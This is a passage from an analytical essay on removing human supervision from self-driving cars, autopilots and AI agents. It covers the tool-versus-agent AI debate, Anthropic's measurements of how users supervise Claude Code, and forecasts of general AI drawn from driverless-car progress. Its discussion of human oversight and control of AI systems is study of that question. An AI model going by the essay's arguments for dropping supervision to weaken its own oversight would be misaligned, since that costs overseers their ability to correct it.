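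This is still a real reduction in supervision. Suppose each stop takes three minutes of somebody's time and the cars average 15 miles per hour. Staff would then spend about 88 hours a day helping, which is less than half of one per cent of the roughly 24,000 hours the cars would drive. Waymo has also avoided Bainbridge's problem by giving people a different job. Staff wait for a car to signal for help, so they don't have to stay alert in case it makes a mistake. Karpathy is more sceptical, and has said that companies have mostly moved the person somewhere passengers can't see, rather than removing them.

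Tesla's driverless record is shorter and harder to interpret. The company launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and according to Electrek it removed the employees only in early 2026. Musk had predicted that the service would reach half the US population by the end of 2025 (The Standard, *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*). By July 2026 driverless rides were available in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa (Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*). Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have a safety driver.

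The total of unsupervised miles has risen fast since then:

| Date in 2026 | Tesla's reported total |
|---|---|
| July | 380,000 unsupervised miles |
| Early September | 1 million unsupervised miles |
| 21 October | Nearly 2 million unsupervised miles |
| 2 December | 10 million "autonomous" miles |

The last figure may not be comparable, because Tesla didn't specify whether it includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). But 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026) reports that the fleet was covering about 230,400 miles a day, nearly three times as many as six weeks earlier. If the daily distance rose steadily, the fleet drove about six and a half million miles in those six weeks, so most of the 10 million could well be unsupervised. In late October, Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) put Waymo's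 weekly mileage at seven times Tesla's, though the gap has probably narrowed a good deal since.

These distances are too short to establish much about deaths. An average American driver would have about a 90 per cent chance of covering 10 million miles without a death. Tesla's safety claims from July are weaker still. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles without a "notable" incident, a term it chose itself (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Human drivers in Waymo's cities would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and one in four would have none. Reports of trouble are equally hard to interpret. Tesla's Cybercab, a taxi with no pedals or steering wheel, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, but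 that can't be turned into a rate without the miles driven and the severity of each crash.

But ten million miles would be plenty for comparing injury crashes, since human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 38 over that distance. Tesla could largely settle the question by publishing its driverless miles and crashes in the same form as Waymo.

Tesla's next target is to remove the driver from customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027. Elluswamy described this as owners adding their cars to Tesla's taxi network, so the cars would drive alone only where the taxis already do (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Tesla has also begun selling the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990 plus $299 a month (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale*). Its owners have no way to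 take over, so they can use it only where the software can drive.

Software from Tesla's driver-assistance system now drives alone, and a fleet of supervised cars helped to train it. If Urmson meant that such software could never do so, he was too pessimistic. But rather than letting its customers watch the road less and less, Tesla put its own cars into a small part of one city with an employee in each, took the employee out and then enlarged the area, much as Waymo had done. Austin's zone grew from about 272 square miles early in 2026 to 689 in December, though 凤凰网 reports that cars don't accept rides in every part of it. In the middle of the year Tesla had 1.48 million subscriptions to the supervised system, more than a thousand for each taxi in its current fleet, and those drivers still have to watch the road.

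### Gyroscopes and radio beams

Aviation has had much longer to withdraw human supervision. In June 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on the wing. Sperry's device used gyroscopes as a fixed reference because a spinning gyroscope resists being tilted. When the mechanic's weight tipped the aircraft, the device detected the change in angle and moved the control surfaces to level the wings, using the same kind of feedback loop that autopilots use now.

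In 1947 a US Air Force transport crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, including take-off and landing. Pilots who read about the flight might reasonably have expected automation to replace them within twenty years.

Landing passengers automatically took longer, because it had to work almost every time. British engineers wanted a way to land in fog, and in June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. The aircraft followed radio beams from the runway and then used a radio altimeter to measure its height in the last few seconds. To land gently, it had to descend more slowly as it got lower. A common rule for this is

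descent rate = h / τ

where h is the height and τ is a fixed time. If τ is 5 seconds, the aircraft descends at 3 metres per second when it is 15 metres up, and at 1 metre per second when it is 5 metres up. By this rule alone it would never quite touch the ground, so engineers add a small constant rate of descent.

The designers aimed for no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. They couldn't test that many landings, so they relied on redundancy. The Trident had three control channels, and if one channel's output differed from the other two, the system disconnected it. If each channel independently has a chance p of failing during a landing, the chance that two fail is about 3p². With p at one in 10,000, this is about three in 100 million, or about a third of the limit.

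This worked because the task was narrow. The runway had a radio beam, air traffic controllers kept other aircraft away, and the engineers could list nearly everything that might break. Nobody can make a similar list for a city street. The pilots also stayed, because they had to decide whether to land, check that the system was working and take over if it wasn't.

### When the autopilot lets go

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when people have to take over from a very reliable machine. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The probes that measure airspeed were redundant, like the Trident's channels, but ice crystals blocked more than one of them. The autopilot disconnected because the readings were no longer reliable.

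The aircraft was still flying normally. It would probably have continued to do so if the pilots had kept its angle and engine power about the same until the readings recovered, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

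France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the crew never identified the stall, although the warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute. Neither of the two pilots at the controls had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had described a very similar problem 26 years earlier. Autopilots fly nearly all of the cruise, so pilots get almost no practice at flying it by hand, and they have to take over just when doing so becomes difficult.

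The accident also exposes something that the earlier formula for crashes leaves out. A supervisor can miss a problem, but can also turn a manageable problem into a disaster. If h is the rate of crashes that takeovers cause, then

crash rate = f × m + h

Removing human supervisors makes sense once they cause more crashes than they prevent. For airliners, nobody knows exactly where that point is, partly because investigators study accidents in detail while hardly anyone records the routine flights on which a pilot corrected a problem.

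In November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas A380 shortly after it left Singapore, and the debris cut through wiring and damaged several other systems. The aircraft's computers produced dozens of warnings. The five pilots who happened to be in the cockpit spent about 50 minutes working through them and deciding which ones mattered before trying to land. All 469 people on board survived. An autopilot can't do that job, because its designers would have had to foresee that particular combination of damage.

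### Flying with fewer pilots

Pilots are usually the fallback for automation, but some small aircraft now carry a system that acts as the fallback for the pilot. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can start Garmin's Autoland by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on distance, weather, runway length and fuel, announces on the radio what it is doing, lands, and stops the engine on the runway. The FAA first approved it in 2020.

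Autoland's first use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system took over and landed near Denver without help. According to the aircraft's operator, the two pilots on board were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to let the system continue. The landing is strong evidence that a machine can finish a flight alone, but weaker evidence that an aircraft could do without pilots, because Autoland only has to handle the rest of one flight, while air traffic controllers clear other aircraft out of its way.

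Airliners are much further from flying without pilots. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, and perhaps later having only one pilot on board. A study of both ideas for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot alone in the cruise was as safe as two at work.

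Most of the difficulties concern the remaining pilot. Someone alone in a quiet cockpit may fall asleep, become ill or make a mistake with nobody there to notice. A colleague woken in an emergency needs time to become fully alert, and a trip to the toilet leaves the controls unattended. On Air France 447, two pilots were at the controls while the captain rested; under the proposed arrangement there would have been one. A better cockpit might solve some of these problems, for example by monitoring the pilot's health, but it would have to do more than fly accurately.

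Yet airlines have withdrawn people from the cockpit step by step. A long-distance airliner in the late 1940s might have had two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. Better radios replaced the radio operator, navigation computers replaced the navigator, and automatic monitoring of the engines and other systems replaced the flight engineer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new airliners could fly safely with two people. Engineers could describe each of the specialised jobs they automated in detail, but the two remaining pilots have to deal with situations that nobody described in advance.

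The standard for replacing pilots is also very high. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to be no more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, showing this from experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. The world's airliners fly around 80 million hours a year, so they would need nearly forty years to fly that many. Engineers avoid needing that much experience by analysing each component and adding backups, as they did for the Trident. Nobody has a comparable way to analyse a pilot's judgement, so it is hard to prove that a machine matches it. Liability and certification give companies further reasons to keep a pilot.

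Autopilots stayed narrow because engineers had little reason to give them other work, though in principle they could have done so while a pilot watched. Each improvement was meant to make flying more accurate or to cover another part of the flight. An altitude loop with hand-written rules contains no more knowledge after working for a million hours than it did on the first day. It is reliable because its rules leave out everything except the one quantity it controls.

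### Independence without breadth

Removing a system's human supervision and widening the range of work it can do therefore seem to be separate achievements. In the cases so far, systems that lost their supervisors haven't regularly become able to do new kinds of work, and systems haven't had to lose their supervisors before they could become broader. The claim would be wrong if either pattern appeared.

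| System | Does it work without a person watching? | Has it gained kinds of task beyond its original one? |
|---|---|---|
| Airport shuttle on an enclosed track | Yes | No |
| Waymo taxi | Yes, with remote help when it asks | No |
| Tesla taxi | Yes, in selected areas | No |
| Airliner autopilot | No | No, though it covers more of the flight |
| Garmin's Autoland | Yes, for the rest of one flight | No |
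| GPT-3 | No, people read and used each answer | Yes, from predicting text to translating, summarising and simple programming |
| RT-2 | No, researchers ran every trial | Partly, it followed new kinds of instruction with familiar movements |

Tesla is the hardest case to classify, because the company uses some of the same networks in its cars and its Optimus robot. But it was already sharing them by 2023, when every Tesla on the road still needed a driver, so the sharing didn't depend on removing supervision. There is also no sign that removing it in 2026 made the software better at controlling a robot.

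Small delivery drones are another possible exception, since they already often fly without anyone steering them, although they still only deliver packages. They can fly this way partly because a crash is much less serious when the aircraft is light and carries no people.

The separation may not hold all the way to Level 5. If driving is "AI-complete", no car could handle every road and strange situation alone without broader abilities. Waymo already gets some of that breadth from its vision-language model and relies on remote staff for the rest. In California, its cars stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, even as collisions per mile fell.

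## Whether anyone has reason to turn supervised tools into independent agents

If making software work without supervision and making it do many kinds of jobs are separate achievements, a company needs a reason to pay for each. Taking the driver out of a taxi saves a wage. The benefit of having the taxi's software do other jobs too is less obvious. Since 2012, writers on AI safety have argued about whether people will be content with machines that advise them or will let machines act, and their arguments also apply to cars and aircraft.

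### Showing a plan and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started the debate by criticizing the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. An AI system first calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. It is a tool if it then displays the result for people to use or ignore, and an agent if it carries out the action itself. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution. He concluded that even a general AI could run as a tool, and would be much safer that way.

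Many aircraft have both a flight director and an autopilot. The flight director calculates the pitch and bank needed to follow a route and shows them as bars on a display, and the pilot moves the controls to match. When the pilot switches on the autopilot, servos carry out the same commands. By Karnofsky's definition, switching it on turns a tool into an agent, but the aircraft can't do any new kind of job. Becoming an agent in this sense therefore doesn't make a system more general.

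Much of a driving aid's work would be useless if the aid only advised the driver. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second displayed advice to brake and the driver took 1.5 seconds to respond, the car would travel 45 metres before it began to slow. So engineers let the car act and had the driver supervise it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that most software acts without human approval, and that programs that make suggestions are just more visible to us. A car, for example, changes the fuel mix or applies stability control without the driver's approval. He argued that getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or helps too little.

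Karnofsky was willing to let an AI collect data with less supervision, as long as engineers dropped each step of human review only after experience had shown that the step worked as intended. Waymo and Tesla withdrew their safety drivers in a similar way. Karnofsky (2016) later wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI, but had dropped that explanation as he got to know the field.

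### Speed and learning

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known case against relying on tools. Part of it is about speed. If a person accounts for a share f of the time a process takes, then however fast the software becomes, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most

1 / f

If a trading program spends half of each decision waiting for a person, faster software can at most double its overall speed, so a firm that removes the person will beat one that doesn't.

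This doesn't apply to supervised driving, because the driver watches while the car moves. The driver adds no time, so f is close to zero and removing the driver doesn't shorten the trip. The same is true of a pilot who monitors an autopilot. A company that removes the person saves the cost of their time, which matters a great deal in a taxi and much less in an airliner.

Branwen also argues that keeping people involved eventually makes the results worse. In chess matches where people teamed up with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were losing more often because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Branwen suspects that airline pilots may have reached a similar point, since human error now causes most accidents. However, accident figures leave out the flights that pilots saved.

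The other part of the case is that an agent can learn more efficiently by choosing its own actions and data, since some data are much more useful than others. Suppose engineers want to estimate the sum of a car's average time through crowded junctions and its average time along empty motorways. If the standard deviation of the times is nine times as large at junctions, the best plan is to take 90 of every 100 measurements there. Splitting the measurements evenly would require 64 per cent more of them for the same precision.

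Choosing what to learn from is a real advantage, but engineers can do this for the car by picking useful clips, as Tesla's engineers do. Choosing actions just to learn from them is also much riskier on a road than in a chess program. A car can't safely try several ways of approaching a cyclist to see which is worst, although software in a simulator can. A conventional autopilot doesn't learn, so it gains nothing either way.

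Branwen offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, so it should never do worse than one if it has enough data to learn when acting helps. The proof doesn't account for the work of showing that the agent won't act at the wrong moment. For example, the maker of a car that can do many things besides drive has to show that it won't do any of them on a motorway.

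### Wanting to arrive

Branwen writes that we really want to be at our destination without driving, not to get good directions from Google Maps. That is a good reason to build a driverless taxi, but the demand is for independence, and a taxi that can only drive satisfies it completely.

Drexler argues more generally that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every ability. He concludes that commercial and military competition creates demand for better services, including narrow agents, but gives people little practical reason to build one agent with open-ended goals of its own. He still expects scientific curiosity and long-held ambitions to lead people to build such agents, unless somebody prevents it.

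He uses self-driving cars to show that even learning works better outside the individual machine. If N cars pool their experience, they collect a given amount in 1/N of the time, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. If engineers fix each new error promptly, it happens to roughly one car in the fleet, so any given car in a fleet of a million has about a one-in-a-million chance of experiencing it. A car that learned only from its own trips couldn't compete. This gives carmakers a reason not to let each car learn new skills by itself, as a general agent would.

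Drexler also accepts that the need for speed favours machine control, but only for some decisions. A computer should control a vehicle or a defensive missile because a person would react too slowly. A long-term strategy leaves time for people to choose among options that an AI proposes. In a car, the computer should therefore handle the braking while the passenger chooses the destination.

His argument is weaker for jobs that involve many services. Someone who has to book a van, check the weather and pass the results to an aircraft becomes the slow step, and Branwen's formula then applies in full. Such jobs create demand for a general agent to coordinate the work, but the van's software still only has to accept an address.

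### Costs and gains

A company that considers widening a system has to compare roughly these amounts:

net gain = labour saved + development reused + new sales − testing − liability − computing

The main gain from removing a driver is the saving on labour. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour and an average speed of 15 miles per hour, a taxi driver costs $1.33 a mile. Remote staff working 0.5% as many hours at the same wage would cost less than a cent a mile. Airlines have a weaker incentive. If two pilots together cost $600 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, they add $4 an hour to the cost of each passenger, compared with $20 for someone alone in a taxi. Software that can only drive or fly would be enough to achieve either saving.

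Being able to reuse development work is a better reason to build a system with many skills, at least for companies such as Tesla and XPENG that make both cars and robots. But reuse reduces the work of building a new skill without reducing the work of testing it. To be 95 per cent confident that serious failures happen less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours of operation without one. For ten different jobs they need about three million hours, because a car's record on the road is not evidence of how safely a robot will work in a kitchen.

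Companies take on more liability as drivers supervise less. Even at Level 2, the driver's responsibility doesn't fully protect the maker. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Without a driver, the maker or operator has no driver to share the blame with. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act (2024), the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised system is driving it, and a company has to answer for it instead.

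Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If each crash cost $100,000 on average, a figure invented for this rough calculation, a car driven 12,000 miles a year at that rate would cost $4,560 a year in claims. Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would lower that to about $820. A maker wouldn't pay for crashes that other people caused, but the difference may still determine whether it can afford to remove the driver. It could estimate these costs from the long record of car crashes, but no comparable record exists for a machine that might do anything.

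Onboard computing is another expense. A 500-watt computer in a car averaging 15 miles per hour uses 33 watt-hours a mile, which adds about 13 per cent to the consumption of an electric car that otherwise needs 250. A private car is also parked for most of the day, with its computer idle. A data centre can use the same model to serve other people while one user is away, and requests that don't involve steering can wait a second or two for an answer.

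Finally, open-ended goals have no value in a car. Passengers don't want a car to travel for its own purposes, and they would consider it defective if it replaced their destination with one it rated as better.

### Approval for a stated job

Regulators approve a system for a particular function, which further raises the cost of making it do more. Developers of aircraft software usually seek approval by following DO-178C, a standard that the American organization RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts. Engineers classify the software by the worst effect a failure could have, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). They then write down what the software must do, and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and all the code back to a requirement. They have to remove code that serves no requirement, or show that it can't run by accident.

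Level A software also needs tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an autopilot may engage only if the pilot has pressed the button, the aircraft is above a minimum height, and the sensors agree. Engineers need at least four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different condition fails each time.

This ties approval closely to the stated function. A maker that added conversation to a Level A autopilot would have to test the conversation software to the same standard or isolate it so that it couldn't affect the flying. A large neural network fits the method badly because its abilities are spread over millions of learned numbers, and engineers can't trace each one to a requirement.

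The newest rules for cars are more flexible. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The maker has to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for parallel global rules, requires the case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the maker has to keep monitoring the system after it goes on sale.

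A learned network can satisfy rules like these, since they don't require anyone to trace each line of code. But the claim the maker has to prove is still about driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an active system performs the "tactical and operational functions", which means choosing manoeuvres and carrying them out. A maker could base its system on a general model, but the model's other abilities wouldn't help it satisfy the rules, and the maker would probably have to show that they don't interfere with the driving.

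### The case for keeping people involved

Some researchers think human supervision should and will last. David Mindell, an MIT engineer, historian and pilot, argued in his book *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) that full autonomy is the wrong goal. According to MIT News' *Robots and us*, he based this on forty years of examples. NASA first expected the Apollo astronauts to be little more than passengers, but eventually used the onboard computer to give them control of the landing. Engineers expected submersibles to explore the sea floor alone, but better communications made them more useful when people stayed in contact with them. Mindell's ideal was a "perfect 5" on a ten-point scale of automation.

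Mindell's forecast for cars was too pessimistic. In *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*, a 2015 interview in IEEE Spectrum, he expected driverless cars only in controlled places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and asked who had demonstrated a driverless car that was safer. Waymo has since demonstrated one in ordinary traffic in more than a dozen cities. Mindell was right that people would stay somewhere in the network, since Waymo's cars still call for help, but those people no longer supervise the driving.

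In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a looser kind of control. They agree with Branwen that having a person approve every action seldom works, because the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses to a less careful competitor. But they argue that people can also audit a system before its release, monitor it and step in when necessary, limit what it can access, and build in automatic stops. They expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work, mostly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

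They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was careful and leads the industry, while Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records, gave up their driverless projects. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent. The example is better evidence that the market rewards safety than that supervision will last, because the safest of the four companies had also gone furthest in removing the driver.

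### How much independence users give software agents

Software agents offer a more direct test of how closely people supervise when they can choose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it asks for approval before each action, but users can approve everything in advance and interrupt it at any time. Anthropic measured "turns", the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops.

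| Measure | Before, or with less experience | After, or with more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (top one in 1,000) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Sessions with everything approved in advance | About 20%, new users | Over 40%, after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, after about 10 sessions | About 9%, experienced users |
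| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4, August 2025 | 3.3, December 2025 |

The median turn length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January as many new users arrived. The rise in advance approval may exaggerate how much people's trust grew, since those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

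Experienced users both approved more in advance and interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic attributes this to their watching for trouble instead of checking each step. The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On difficult work it asked more often than people interrupted it, so part of the supervision had come to resemble Waymo's remote help.

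Branwen was right that people would give up approving every step. But Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that people didn't stop supervising. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and it couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the work later. The figures date from early 2026, and agents have become more capable since. If users of newer agents interrupt them less and less while giving them longer jobs, that would count against the prediction that supervision will last.

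Users can experiment because mistakes in software are usually easy to undo, for example by restoring yesterday's version of a file. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible. A carmaker has to prove much more before it gives its software the same freedom, because a collision can't be undone.

Companies that want to sell a general agent therefore have little reason to start with a driving aid. Language-model agents already do many kinds of work, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are making them more independent because users want it. A carmaker can put one of these models in the car without letting it steer. Tesla did this in 2025 with the chatbot Grok, which at first couldn't give the car any commands. A later update let it set the destination.

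## What progress in driving says about when general AI will arrive

Even if general AI doesn't grow out of driving systems, the slow progress of driverless cars may be evidence about how soon to expect it. Most adults can learn to drive, so a machine with human-level general ability should be able to drive too. For more than a decade, companies have promised cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and they have repeatedly missed their deadlines. Some forecasters conclude that general AI is also further off than its developers claim.

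### Driving as a lower bound

In May 2019, Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, called driving a "lower bound" on human-level intelligence. A car doesn't need general intelligence to drive, he argued, but anything with general intelligence ought to be able to drive a car. If D is the date when a machine can first drive as well as a person on any road, and G is the date of the first human-level general AI, then

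G ≥ D

For D, Brooks borrowed a figure from Chris Urmson, who by then ran the self-driving company Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly over the next 30 to 50 years, which would put D between 2049 and 2069. Brooks considered this a very low bound for general AI, which he expected much later. In a survey of 18 experts, he had answered 2200, while the average was 2099. The inequality alone doesn't contradict that average, so his claim that the other experts were too optimistic depends on his judgement that general AI is far harder than driving.

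Urmson's figure is also a doubtful value for D. One reader pointed to interviews in which Urmson predicted that small driverless services would appear within five years and then take 30 to 50 years to spread. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5, driving on any road without a human. If the reader was right, most of those decades are the time it takes to replace the world's cars, which can happen long after a machine first drives well.

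The inequality can also be used to predict progress in driving from a forecast of general AI. Someone with good reason to expect general AI by 2035 can conclude that cars will drive anywhere by about then, and that Urmson was too pessimistic. Brooks can therefore infer a late date for general AI only from a forecast about cars that is more reliable than the forecasts about general AI.

Brooks's short-term forecasts were good. Musk had said that in 2020 a million Teslas would be reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention, and Brooks predicted that there would be no driverless Tesla taxis at the end of that year. Tesla had none until 2026. But Brooks also argued from the fact that no experimental service anywhere ran on public roads without a safety person on board, and Waymo changed that the following year. Only his condition that a taxi should go wherever an ordinary taxi can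 is still unmet. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo enlarged five of its service areas within a week in October, but they still have boundaries.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument in late 2023, after Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, disclosed how much its cars relied on remote staff. His article *Rethinking “driverless cars”* called this driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. He wrote that if real self-driving was still so hard after more than $100 billion of investment, hopes of general AI arriving soon were probably "wildly unrealistic".

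Marcus complained that nobody published clean figures on remote help. California's regulator now collects some, and Waymo's cars there average 206 miles between stops for help. Cruise's staff had stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to a New York Times report that readers quoted in the comments on Kokotajlo's *AGI is easier than robotaxis* (2023). Waymo's figure is at least 40 times as high, though the two companies may not count the same events. Marcus also expected people to see the whole industry as an "epic fail" within a few years. He was right about Cruise, which gave up, but wrong about Waymo. He also predicted that customers' own cars wouldn't work as driverless taxis this decade, but Tesla hopes to achieve this in 2027.

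Yarrow Bouchard turned the argument into a question about probability in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 December 2023. Bouchard, in *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, asked how likely it was that nobody would have reached Level 5 by 2023 if general AI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035. Driving looked like an easy task that AI should master early. In symbols, with "soon" for general AI by 2035 and "late" for no Level 5 by 2023:

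odds(soon | late) = odds(soon) × P(late | soon) / P(late | not soon)

Suppose someone gives general AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2035. They think there was a 60 per cent chance that self-driving cars would be late if general AI arrives by then, and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. The delay should lower their estimate for general AI to about 39 per cent. If they raise the 60 per cent to 90, the estimate falls only to about 49. The argument depends on how surprising the delay would be if general AI were coming soon, and most critics argue that it wouldn't be surprising.

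Nobody has reached Level 5 since Bouchard's post, so its factual premise still holds. Its title was already out of date in Phoenix, where the public could hail a driverless Waymo, and people in more than a dozen cities can now do the same. Steven Byrnes objected the day after the post appeared that twelve years is a long time in AI. Twelve years earlier, neural networks had been a minor part of the field, so a new method could still grow from almost nothing by 2035.

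### Why cars might be late anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued that driving is harder than it looks because a driver's mistakes can kill someone, unlike most mistakes a remote worker makes. He asked readers to imagine that cars and people bounced off each other unharmed. He thought we would probably already have had driverless taxis in that world, with trips taking perhaps 20 per cent longer because of the crashes.

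This is probably the best of the replies, and it fits what happened. Tesla's software was good enough for hundreds of thousands of customers to use under their own supervision several years before it drove anyone unsupervised. But the reply applies only to forecasts of general AI for work where mistakes are tolerable. An agent that doses patients or flies an aircraft would have to meet a standard like the one that delayed self-driving cars.

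Kokotajlo's other main point was that computing power is harder to add to a car than to a data centre running a language model. He estimated that a network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a Tesla and reduce its range by 6 per cent. Bouchard found this the most plausible objection, but wondered why Tesla didn't fill the boot of one car with processors to see whether that worked. Such a test would show whether network size was the obstacle, but it would also have to deal with speed, because broad driving models plan slowly even on powerful processors.

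A further reply is that slow progress with older driving systems is poor evidence about today's general models, because engineers built those systems by joining modules by hand, while the general models are large networks trained on very broad data. Tesla's history fits this, since it moved to an end-to-end network before it took employees out of its taxis. Waymo's fits less well, because it opened its Phoenix service three years before Google released Gemini, the model it now uses to train part of its system. Hand-joined modules may have slowed Waymo's expansion, but they didn't prevent driverless operation.

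Kokotajlo also gave a good argument against his own view. A general AI needs many more skills than a driver, so at least one of them is likely to be harder than driving. If each of 300 skills independently had just a 1 per cent chance of being harder, the chance that at least one was would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

He answered that AI might speed up AI research before it had mastered every skill, and that the faster research could then supply the rest. No task in AI research seemed harder to him than driving safely. Some recent evidence supports the speed-up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted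 most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

### Comparing driving with software

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a measure that allows a rough comparison between driving and other work. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. METR fits a curve to results from tasks of many lengths:

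p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of two hours would succeed at about 65 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks. These rates are averages, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

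In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared time horizons for several kinds of work. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. That is a gain of about 50 per cent a year, compared with at least a fourfold gain for software and reasoning.

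METR couldn't calculate the driving figure in the same way, because nobody gives a car a set of tasks of different lengths. It used the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over or the system switches off. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If failures occur at a constant rate, with an average time M between them, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/M). Setting this to one half gives

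h = M × ln 2 ≈ 0.69M

For example, a car that averaged 300 miles between disengagements, with half of those miles in cities, would average 7.5 hours of driving between disengagements and have a horizon of about 5.2 hours.

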